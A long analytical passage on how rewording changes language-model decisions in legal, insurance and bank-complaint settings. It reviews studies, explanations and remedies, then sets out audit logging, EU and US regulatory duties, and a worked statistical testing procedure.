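Choi, a legal scholar, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the models' probabilities varied considerably across the paraphrases. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports this variation but not how often the verdict changes. The objection is sound because a probability can vary widely without changing the verdict. The insurance test avoids this problem by counting verdicts, but it used older models.

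People without a lawyer tend to describe their problems differently from the experts who write benchmarks. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal test cases in calm everyday language and again in the language of someone in distress. Across the three frontier models tested, the effect ranged from almost none to a significant decline at each step. Some distressed versions improved the answer by giving more emphasis to an important point. Those versions may have been clearer than the originals and therefore not quite equivalent to them.

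Rates are much higher in tests designed to persuade the model. *AFL-Law* presented 100 Indian Supreme Court cases in neutral terms and then in terms that favoured one side. The slanted version changed GPT-5.4's verdict in 71% of cases, and in 76% at a higher reasoning effort. With 100 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. These rates indicate how easily an advocate could sway the model, but they don't measure the effect of neutral rewording.

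### Do human experts do better?

Defenders of legal AI point out that human professionals are inconsistent too. *Generative Gap Filling* cites the large literature on unwanted variation in professional judgment and argues that a model's uncertainty can at least be measured, so lawyers can decide when to rely on the model.

Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers to legal questions about insurance coverage with those of more than 1,300 US adults, about 30 per scenario. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule that always says "covered". The 83% figure is generous because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". In one scenario, a policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water. An artist's bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered",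 but only 17% of people agreed.

Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases. Judges, lawyers and laypeople also disagreed with one another, and Martínez concluded that models can track the public's view at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues, working from similar numbers, argue instead that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no dependable sign of when.

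Both conclusions can be right. A model that judges ordinary usage no worse than a judge's own guess may still be useful as a second opinion. But that doesn't mean its answer should settle the case, particularly when a lawyer can try several wordings and submit only the reply that most helps their side.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people 25 difficult questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers broadly matched people's but varied less. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT an appeal that judges and law students had decided in earlier experiments. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges, although they avoided mentioning it. GPT cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. In three cases, a judge voted to overturn the conviction after giving reasons that supported upholding it.

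These comparisons show that judges disagree, respond to things they don't mention and sometimes contradict themselves, but not how often a judge would change a decision if someone reworded the same facts. Sympathy for a defendant comes from information about the defendant rather than from the wording, and disagreement between two people is different from one person giving two answers. The insurance study doesn't measure this either, because it reworded the question only for the models.

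A direct comparison would give the same equivalence sets to professionals and models. Each professional could see only one version of a case, because anyone who saw two would recognise the second and try to be consistent. The researchers would have to assign versions at random and compare groups. That would show whether a wording changes the overall share of refusals, but not which individual decisions it would reverse. Models are easier to test because they can answer every version without remembering the others.

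Even if professionals turned out to be just as sensitive to wording, the consequences would differ. Twenty claims handlers who each read a policy slightly differently make errors in different directions. If an insurer replaces them with one model and one template, a badly chosen phrase in the template can push the decision on every claim in the same direction.

### How far the tests resemble real use

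The medical questions above came with all the necessary facts and a list of possible answers, which real users don't provide. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that legal benchmarks measure the upper limit of performance because experts have already prepared the cases, while people who represent themselves bury important facts, leave others out and misunderstand the law. *InsufficiencyBench* tests the effect of omissions with 58 legal questions and 144 versions that lack a fact needed to decide the outcome. A model should respond to those versions by asking for the missing fact, so a changed answer can be appropriate.

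Priest's study of bank complaints, described in the first section, is closer to real work because it started from complaints that customers had actually made. It is also the soundest test from finance. Rewording changed decisions about money at rates of 2.6% to 6.3%, which are lower than most of the rates in this section. But the tasks, models and rewordings all differ, so the lower rates don't show that finance is safer than medicine.

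In a working product, the user's words are only part of the prompt. Software usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, and may also add documents or stored information about the user. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), on financial analysis, separates three places where wording can have an effect: the search for evidence, the reading of that evidence, and the way the prompt presents stored information about the user. A reworded question may retrieve different documents, and the different facts in them could change the answer even if the model itself were insensitive to wording. Yun and colleagues gave the models fixed documents, so their test excludes this effect.

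None of these experiments included a professional who reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it, so the reported rates describe drafts rather than final decisions. A doctor would probably notice a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient. A reviewer would have more trouble noticing a flip between two defensible readings of an insurance policy, because they would see only one of them and it would look reasonable.

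## Why rewording changes answers and what reduces the effect

Nobody has fully explained why a model's answer depends on wording. A near-tie, like the 52% to 48% split in the late-fee example, explains how a small shift can reverse a decision, but not what causes the shift. Researchers have looked for the cause in how software splits text into tokens, how familiar a phrasing is to the model, and the model's internal states.

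### Tokens and familiar phrasing

The way a prompt is split into tokens can change some of a model's answers even when the text stays the same. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested two ways of tokenising the space before an answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% on MMLU when the space and letter shared a token and 61.5% when they didn't. With numbered options it scored 62.2% both ways, as expected, because its tokeniser always splits a space from a number. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt produced very different documents.

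*Train It and Forget It* (2025) hypothesises that some tokens do harm because they were rare in the training data, so the model never learned to use them well. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) scored how badly a tokeniser breaks up the words in a prompt and checked whether the scores predicted errors. On TREC, the dataset of questions to be sorted by type, at least one version of the score predicted errors for each of four models. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, no version predicted errors for any of three models, so broken words can't be the whole explanation.

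A model may also handle a phrasing better if its training data included similar text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates familiarity from the probability a model assigns to the key words of a statement. It finds that unfamiliar, synthetic statements often made models' judgements less stable than other kinds of statements did.

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, found that models were more likely to answer a reworded quiz question correctly if it stayed close to the original. They suggest that the models may have seen the originals in training. But a paraphrase that is less similar to the original is also more likely to change the question. For example, one original question asked for the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, and a rewording asked for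 the "geographical location", which allows answers other than Khartoum.

### The Taylor expansion argument

Liu and Chu give a mathematical account of what happens inside the model. At each layer, the model represents the prompt as a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it eventually predicts the next token. Call the states for two equivalent prompts h₀ and h₁, and the difference between them Δh. The gradient, g, records how quickly the log probability of the correct answer changes as each number in h₀ moves slightly. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight line near h₀. The effect of rewording is then roughly the change in each number times its gradient, added up:

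Δ log π ≈ g · Δh

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a limit on the size of this effect:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If either length is close to zero, rewording can have little effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient got smaller in later layers, but the distance between the two states rose from almost 0 to about 70, and the limit rose too. Liu and Chu conclude that models move equivalent prompts apart internally, which makes different answers possible.

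But the effect can be well below the limit, because it depends on the direction of Δh as well as its size. Suppose each state has only two numbers and g is (0.3, 0.4). If Δh is also (0.3, 0.4), the effect is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which is exactly the limit. If Δh is (0.4, −0.3), the limit is still 0.25 but the effect is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. The straight-line approximation also works only when Δh is small, and nothing in the argument shows that 70 is small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

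They contrast language models with an image classifier, in which the states for pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. But they scaled the classifier's states to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 between the language model's states shows that they didn't scale those in the same way. The language model's states may get longer from layer to layer, which would widen the gap even if their directions stayed as close.

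Liu and Chu also tested the argument. Within each series of models, those with a higher average limit tended to have a worse PromptSensiScore, but each series has only two or three models. In another test, they ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, so the probability typically differed by a factor of about 12. Replacing the state three-quarters of the way through the model cut the average difference to 0.73, or a factor of about 2.

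This confirms that the hidden state carries the effect of wording, but the result is little surprise, because copying one prompt's state into the other's calculation was almost certain to bring the outputs closer. Copying the state also doesn't work as a remedy, because it moves one prompt's answer closer to the other's regardless of which is right.

A stronger test is to train a model to give equivalent prompts similar hidden states and see whether its answers become steadier. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) did this with two small models. On a measure of how much closer a prompt's hidden state is to those of its rewordings than to those of other prompts, the models scored 0.61, up from 0.21 and 0.08 with an earlier version of the method. But their answers varied as much as before or slightly more. The distance between hidden states may therefore be a symptom of wording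 sensitivity rather than a useful target for training.

Liu and Chu's measurements do fit the accuracy results for different kinds of edit. Typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases of one to three words. Their paper is inconsistent on whether using synonyms moves the states more or less than reordering tokens.

### Predicting which prompts are fragile

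Results from Zhuo and colleagues suggest that a low probability for the chosen answer can be a sign that rewording the prompt will change it, but users of many commercial models can't see this probability. Other researchers have looked for signs in the prompt itself.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for 132,000 prompts in all. Qwen-plus answered them and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades had steadier ones:

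average grade = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The standard deviation accounts for 70% of the variance in average grades. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. If ten answers to an instruction score 90 and one scores 30, the 30 lowers the average from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 17. The variants were also far from equivalent, since some buried the task in irrelevant text and others made it deliberately vague, which may justify a different answer.

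Xie and colleagues then looked for words that were unusually common in instructions with high and steady grades. They report technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". These words may only identify the type of task, since "algorithm" appears mostly in programming questions. The chart of the words also has conflicting labels, with the prompts described as highly sensitive in the heading and as robust in the caption.

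Razavi and colleagues tried to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Their dataset, PromptSET, has 11,469 questions from two quiz datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, each with nine rewordings. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a trained text classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with about 52% for always predicting failure. Llama itself predicted that it would answer nearly every prompt correctly, but only 49% of those predictions were right.

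On HotpotQA, the most accurate predictor of Llama's results was right 71% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time, because the published rates imply that Llama answered only about 11% of these prompts correctly. A bank also needs to predict something slightly different, which is whether rewording a question changes if the model gets it right. A question that the model gets wrong under every wording is easy to predict but isn't fragile in this sense.

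### Fixing the template

The simplest remedy is to use one instruction template for every case. This removes variation in the instruction and costs nothing to run. It needs no data unless the bank wants to choose between templates, which requires past cases with known answers. Customers' letters will still vary, and any errors the template causes will persist for as long as it is used.

Choosing the template with the best average score helps less than it might seem, because the best template can differ from case to case. Sadrieh measured the size of this interaction, which the section on rates describes:

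interaction = 1 − (gap between best and worst template over the whole dataset) / (average gap between best and worst template on each case)

The result is 0 if one template is best on every case and another is worst on every case. It averaged 54% across 11 datasets and four models, and was above 70% on some datasets.

A more specific template can reduce ambiguity, as when Errica and colleagues told the model how to classify dates. Xie and colleagues automated this with a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt. They tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task, and Grok's grades became steadier on all six. These are three of them:

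| Task | Average grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The medical answers varied less but became slightly worse. The program may also add requirements that the user never had. In one example, it turns a request for a Python function that sorts a list into a request for one that uses a particular sorting method, QuickSort. The answers then vary less because the new prompt is narrower.

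### Voting across wordings

A bank could have a model paraphrase each complaint several times, decide each version, and use the most common decision. This needs no training data. Suppose each version of a complaint independently has an 80% chance of a YES. Decisions on two versions would differ 32% of the time, but majority votes on two sets of five versions would differ only 11% of the time. If each version has a 50% chance of a YES, voting doesn't help. Voting on five versions also costs at least five times as much as making a single decision, plus the cost of writing the paraphrases.

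In the results from Faghih and colleagues, a majority vote lowered accuracy compared with the original wording in 39 of 52 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised it in eight. But customers don't write like a benchmark, so the average wording is a fairer comparison. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the vote was 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models.

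These votes count how each answer was marked, such as correct or incorrect, which requires an answer key. A working system would count the answers themselves. Counting answers could work better on numerical questions, because two matching right answers can outvote three different wrong ones.

### Self-paraphrasing

Faghih and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training, in which the model writes several paraphrases of a question and then answers with all of them in view. This is meant to help the model retrieve facts it has learned but fails to produce under the original wording. The main drawback is a longer output. They tested seven models on a subset of SimpleQA. The table shows results for five of them before and after self-paraphrasing. The last column is calculated from the others.

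| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

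Faghih and colleagues report an improvement for six of the seven models, but they count only correct answers. GPT-3.5 gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra correct one, because it declined far fewer questions. That would make it much worse for a bank that sends declined cases to staff. GPT-4.1 is the only model in the table that gave more correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o, the one model they count as getting worse, declined more questions and was right more often when it did answer.

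The experiment also doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes answers more consistent. Testing this would require applying it to several wordings of each question and comparing the results.

### Training for consistency

Training can change the model itself, if the organisation has access to its parameters. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a group of related prompts, and a formula gives each one a reward. Training then makes answers with an above-average reward for the group more likely. The reward was:

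reward = α × entropy + β × stability, with α + β = 1

Entropy here measures how varied the symbols in an answer are, as a stand-in for how much information it contains. Stability is high when the answers to two equivalent prompts have similar entropy. The data were real questions about jobs and investments, in pairs that differed only in whether the person was male or female. Training Llama 3.2 1B took only 250 steps with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged.

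On job questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.03. However, neither original gap was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.16), so there may have been little inconsistency to remove. Of 51 individual questions, three had a significant gap before training and two did afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

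The larger problem is that entropy doesn't measure meaning. "The bank owes the customer" and "The customer owes the bank" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy. A model that gave the first answer to men and the second to women would therefore get a perfect stability score.

Sadrieh's methods keep the correct answer as the target under every wording. Ordinary training on several templates averages the adjustment, or gradient, that each template calls for. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pulled in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size. The better-performing of Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES, works in three steps:

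1. It sets the smallest 20% of each template's adjustments to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the adjustments that remain to find the stronger direction.
3. It averages only the adjustments that point that way.

If three templates call for adjustments of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.7, for example, a plain average is 0.1, while Prompt-TIES uses 0.5.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, with about 417,000 examples in total, and tested them on 11 datasets of other kinds. For the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a related method roughly halved the variation in scores across templates. Accuracy fell somewhat for one of them. The advantage disappeared for the two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Each run on several templates took six to ten hours, on one high-end processor for a small model and four for a large one. The method also needs extra memory to hold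 a separate gradient for each template.

Mixing templates in the training data gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models but didn't reliably reduce the variation. An older method, PPCL, adds a penalty when a model's output probabilities differ between wordings. With the two Llama models, this made the probabilities more alike on the kinds of task used in training, but not on new kinds. A bank that trains a model on reworded fee complaints should therefore also test it on other types of complaint, with kinds of rewording that weren't in the training data.

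### When agreement rewards the wrong answer

Suppose a model correctly approves the late-fee refund under two of five wordings and refuses it under the other three. A reward for agreement is the same whether the model learns to approve every time or refuse every time. Refusing is probably easier to learn, because the model already does it more often. Some methods use the model's own predictions as labels for the paraphrased prompts, so when most of those predictions are wrong, training can spread the error to the other wordings.

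Keeping the correct answer as the target reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Sadrieh compared two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on six especially unstable questions. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but at least one of those answers was wrong. Sadrieh's main measure of variation excludes questions that a model never gets right, so that the model gets no credit for failing consistently. But if training turns an unstable question into one the model always gets wrong, that question drops out and the measured variation still falls, so reports of variation also need to include accuracy.

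Training for agreement can also teach a model to ignore small differences that matter. The directional expectation tests described in the first section can check for this. For each pair of equivalent letters, the tester writes a third that changes one decisive fact. For example, if the customer paid on 5 March instead of 3 March, the payment was late and the bank's policy may call for a refusal. The edit should be as small as the harmless ones, or the model could pass by reacting only to large edits. The set should include edits that change the correct answer from YES to NO and edits that change it from NO to YES.

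The tester then counts how often the model gets both the original and the changed letter right. A model that always refuses would score zero. Here are made-up results for one model before training and two possible outcomes:

| | Same decision on equivalent letters | Right on both the original and the changed letter |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 80% |
| After training, first outcome | 98% | 86% |
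| After training, second outcome | 98% | 55% |

A test that measures only the effect of rewording would score the two outcomes equally. In the second, the model's answers have become more consistent partly because they depend less on the facts, and the bank would be better off with the original model.

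## Testing and recording wording sensitivity in audited work

Someone reviewing a bank's refusal of a refund has to reproduce the decision, find out what it was based on, and judge whether the bank treated similar cases alike, and wording sensitivity makes all three tasks harder.

To reproduce the decision, the reviewer needs the exact text that went to the model. Case files often hold something slightly different, such as the customer's letter without the template around it. A prompt rebuilt from such a file has at best the same meaning as the original, in different words. If it produces a different answer, the reviewer can't tell whether the record is wrong, the vendor has updated the model or the new wording changed the answer. Even with the exact prompt, a rerun only shows how stable the answer was, so the saved output is the evidence of what the model originally answered.

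The reason in the file may not be what the decision depended on. If the recorded reason is that the customer paid late, changing that fact and running the case again, as with the loan applicant's debts, is a stronger check than confirming that the customer did pay late.

To find out whether the bank treated similar customers alike, a reviewer needs to test the model on reworded copies of the same complaint letter, which keep the facts the same. Comparing the refusal with other customers' files doesn't settle the question, because two real complaints almost never share every fact. The reviewer can usually find some difference that seems to explain why only one customer got a refund.

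### Rewording until the answer fits

Suppose a claims handler doubts a claim for a leaking roof, but the model recommends paying it. The handler keeps rewording the question until, on the fourth attempt, the model recommends refusing the claim. The file records only that last prompt and the answer, which gives a sensible reason for refusal. If each wording independently had a 30% chance of producing a refusal, four attempts would produce at least one 76% of the time.

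Even an honest handler can skew the files, because people tend to stop when they get the answer they expected and rephrase when they don't. Unexpected answers therefore get more chances to change, and the files drift towards what the staff already believed. A manager can skew every case at once by trying twelve templates and keeping the one that leads to the lowest payouts, and no single file would look odd.

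The main defence is software that logs every call to the model under its case number, including those whose answers nobody used. The first answer under the approved template should stand unless the handler records a reason for running the case again. A reviewer can then pull the cases with several calls and count how many decisions changed in each direction. If 45 of 50 changes went from paying to refusing, somebody should ask why, although an overly generous template could produce the same pattern. The log won't include wordings that a handler tries in a personal chatbot account before typing only the successful one into the insurer's system.

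### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, so it would cover the loan example. Nothing on the list clearly covers complaints about late fees. The Act binds providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the Act, shows that it also covers providers outside the EU that place systems on the market there. A bank that builds its own loan tool on a commercial model is probably both a provider and a deployer.

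The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The articles that matter most for wording are:

| Article | Requirement | Who must meet it | Date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically records events in a log | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
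| 15 | The system is suitably accurate and robust, and performs consistently | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 and 26 | Logs stay on file for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | People whom a decision significantly affects can get an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, duties that the amendments do not address keep their original dates, and Article 86's duty to give an explanation is one of them. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. Judging from these dates, an applicant who demanded an explanation before then might have to argue about whether the right exists yet.

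None of these articles mentions rewording. The closest is the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from its interaction with people. This can reasonably be read to cover a loan decision that changes with the applicant's phrasing. But the article gives no rate at which a system fails, and under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the standard depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

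Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The technical documentation must describe the metrics behind that figure, as aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* explains. Article 15 doesn't prohibit measuring accuracy with one wording per case, so a buyer should ask how many wordings the provider tried. The amended Act also requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A bank could use that agreement to require notice of any change to the underlying model.

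Most systems in use on 2 December 2027 will be exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act doesn't specify whether a new prompt template counts as a significant change, so a bank that relies on this exemption would need legal advice before editing one.

### What US supervisors and audit standards ask for

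From 2011, the main US guidance to banks on managing the risks of their quantitative models was SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other federal agencies, replaced it. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It covers testing, validation, monitoring and documentation, but doesn't mention prompts or rewording.

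A footnote excludes generative AI, and agentic AI that carries out tasks by itself, from the guidance. A language model that decides complaints is presumably generative even if it writes only YES or NO. The footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls for such systems from their own risk management practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the agencies that issued the guidance. Its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

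The guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and have the independence and standing to get it changed. Internal audit generally checks that their work is rigorous rather than repeating it. By analogy, the team that wrote a prompt template should not have the final say on which paraphrases are fair in a wording test, and internal audit should examine the test's method rather than run a second test.

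The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November framework for bank examiners, deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots. The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure could do more harm, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

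A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), emphasises that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Several practices it lists would still help with wording sensitivity. A bank may reassess a system after a material change, adapt its validation to output that varies between runs, and monitor rare harmful events as well as average performance. Such events would seem to include an applicant being denied a mortgage because a reworded prompt changed the model's answer.

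Other examiners are asking about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that US regulators now raise AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

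The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework calls on organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results hold outside the test conditions. It doesn't prescribe a test of rewording, but by inference, an organisation that tested only one wording should record that as a limitation.

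Audit documentation standards offer a more practical rule. International Standard on Auditing 230 and its US counterpart, AS 1215, require auditors to keep records that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. These standards bind auditors of financial statements, not complaints desks, and they don't deal with rewording. A bank could still document its wording test well enough for an outsider to follow it from the file alone.

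### A test in seven steps

A bank could test its complaints system as follows:

1. Write down which output counts as the decision, and how to record refusals to answer and replies that the software can't read.
2. Draw real cases at random from recent files, with extra cases from any group that needs its own result.
3. Have people who know the field reword each case, and have someone else check that both versions call for the same decision.
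4. Run each original twice and each reworded version once, in random order, through the software that handles live cases.
5. Compare the decisions. Where the decision stayed the same, compare the main reason and the confidence.
6. Judge the results against a limit based on the harm that a changed decision would do.
7. Test again after any change to the model, the template or the surrounding software.

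The bank should set the limit in step 6 before it runs anything in step 4, and date the document. Otherwise it can easily measure a rate of 6% and then set the limit at 7%.

The check in step 3 also has to come before anyone sees the answers. A tester who looks for bad paraphrases only among the flips will find reasons to excuse some of those flips, and will keep equally doubtful pairs whose answers matched. Both mistakes make the model look more consistent than it is.

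Writing 400 reworded letters at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. Having a model draft them and people correct them is faster, but the results may read less like real customers' letters. For estimating how often rewording changes the answer overall, one rewording each of 400 letters is more informative than four each of 100, because the answers to different rewordings of the same letter tend to change together. Several rewordings per letter are more useful for finding out which kind of rewording changes the answer.

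When the bank changes models, it should also compare the new decisions with the old ones, because two models can each be very consistent across wordings and still disagree about many customers. Each retest should include some new cases, so that the developer doesn't end up with a template that suits only the original 400 letters.

### An example with 400 complaints

Suppose the bank runs this test on 400 fee complaints, and the first run of each original letter serves as the reference. These are the results, with 95% intervals and the equivalent numbers for 50,000 complaints a year:

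| Compared with the first run | Decisions that changed | Rate | Complaints a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded letter | 24 | 6% (4.1% to 8.8%) | About 3,000 (2,000 to 4,400) |
| Identical letter, sent again | 8 | 2% (1.0% to 3.9%) | About 1,000 (500 to 1,900) |

The 3,000 complaints would have received a different decision if the customer had sent the other version, but not all 3,000 decisions are wrong. If every complaint has one right answer, YES or NO, each of the 24 pairs contains exactly one wrong decision. That makes 24 wrong decisions out of 800, so even if the model makes no other mistakes, about 3% of its decisions are wrong, or 1,500 a year.

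Rewording changed 16 more decisions than repetition did, a difference of 4 percentage points. To calculate the uncertainty in that difference, the bank can't treat the 24 and the 8 as if they came from two separate groups of customers. They come from the same letters, and a close call is likely to change in both comparisons. Both comparisons also share the first run, so if that run happened to give an unusual answer, the repeat and the reworded letter will probably both differ from it. A paired analysis allows for this by sorting the cases according to what happened in each comparison:

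| | Changed on repeat | Same on repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when reworded | 6 | 18 |
| Same when reworded | 2 | 374 |

The difference depends only on the 18 cases that changed only when reworded and the 2 that changed only on repeat, so it is (18 − 2)/400, or 4 percentage points. Its standard error is √(18 + 2 − 16²/400)/400, or 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.2 points. If no case had changed in both comparisons, those counts would have been 24 and 8, and the difference would still have been 4 points, but the interval would have been 1.3 to 6.7. The total number of changes in each comparison is the same either way, so the bank has to keep the results for each case to calculate the interval.

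The difference helps the bank decide whether to work on the wording or on the randomness, but the 24 is still the better measure of harm to customers.

The bank would then look at the reasons in the 376 cases where rewording did not change the decision. Suppose the main reason changed in 45 of them (12%), compared with 20 (5%) of the 392 cases where the repeat gave the same decision. The bank should then be wary of copying the model's reasons into refusal letters, even when it trusts the decisions. It would make the same comparison for confidence by counting the cases that crossed the threshold for an employee check.

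### Setting a limit and choosing a sample size

No law or guidance described above sets a maximum rate, so the bank has to choose one and defend it. It can start with how many people would be affected. If managers would accept having 500 refunds a year depend on how customers phrased their complaints, the limit for 50,000 complaints is 1%. The limit for loans should probably be lower, because losing a loan does more harm than losing $35 and is harder to correct. A system that only drafts decisions can have a higher limit, provided employees check the drafts against the file.

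The bank should compare the limit with the upper end of the interval. In the example, the measured rate is 6% but the true rate could be as high as 8.8%, so the system would fail a limit of 7%. If the system fails, the bank can try the remedies in the previous section, send more cases to staff or restrict the model to drafting.

A test with no flips can also mislead. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result in 300 cases is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which for this bank means 500 complaints a year. The table gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than the limit:

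| Limit | Cases needed if none flip | Cases needed if one flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before it starts testing, the bank has to choose how many cases to test and how many flips to allow. If it tests 299 cases, finds one flip and keeps adding cases until the result is acceptable, it gives a bad system extra chances to pass, much as the claims handler gave the model extra chances to refuse.

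### What a passed test can miss

A locked template fixes only the bank's own words. When a complaint arrives by phone, an employee types a summary of it into the template. One employee might write "customer says he paid on time" and another "customer paid on time", which turns a claim into a fact. A third might add "long-standing customer". A test on customers' own letters doesn't cover these differences, so the bank could also have several employees summarise the same recorded calls and run all their summaries through the model. Where the summaries differ in substance, a changed decision points to a problem with note-taking, and the remedy is staff training.

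A low average can also hide a group that fares badly. The 24 flips in the example might be spread like this:

| Customers | Cases | Flips | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 360 | 12 | 3% (2% to 6%) |
| Writing in a second language | 40 | 12 | 30% (18% to 45%) |
| All | 400 | 24 | 6% (4% to 9%) |

The 6% average describes neither group well. A small group can also look safe by luck, since a group with a true flip rate of about 7% can show no flips in 40 cases. The bank therefore has to draw enough cases from each group it examines. It also has to choose those groups in advance, because if it searches through dozens afterwards, some will look bad by chance.

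The direction of the flips matters too. Suppose all the reworded letters were less formal than the originals, and 19 of the 24 flips went from a refund to a refusal while 5 went the other way. The informal wording would then have led to 14 fewer refunds in 400 cases. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

Testing by ethnicity or health requires sensitive personal data. The amended AI Act allows providers and deployers to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they meet conditions on security, access and deletion. A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by testing writing styles instead, although that won't show which customers write in which style.

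### What to keep on file

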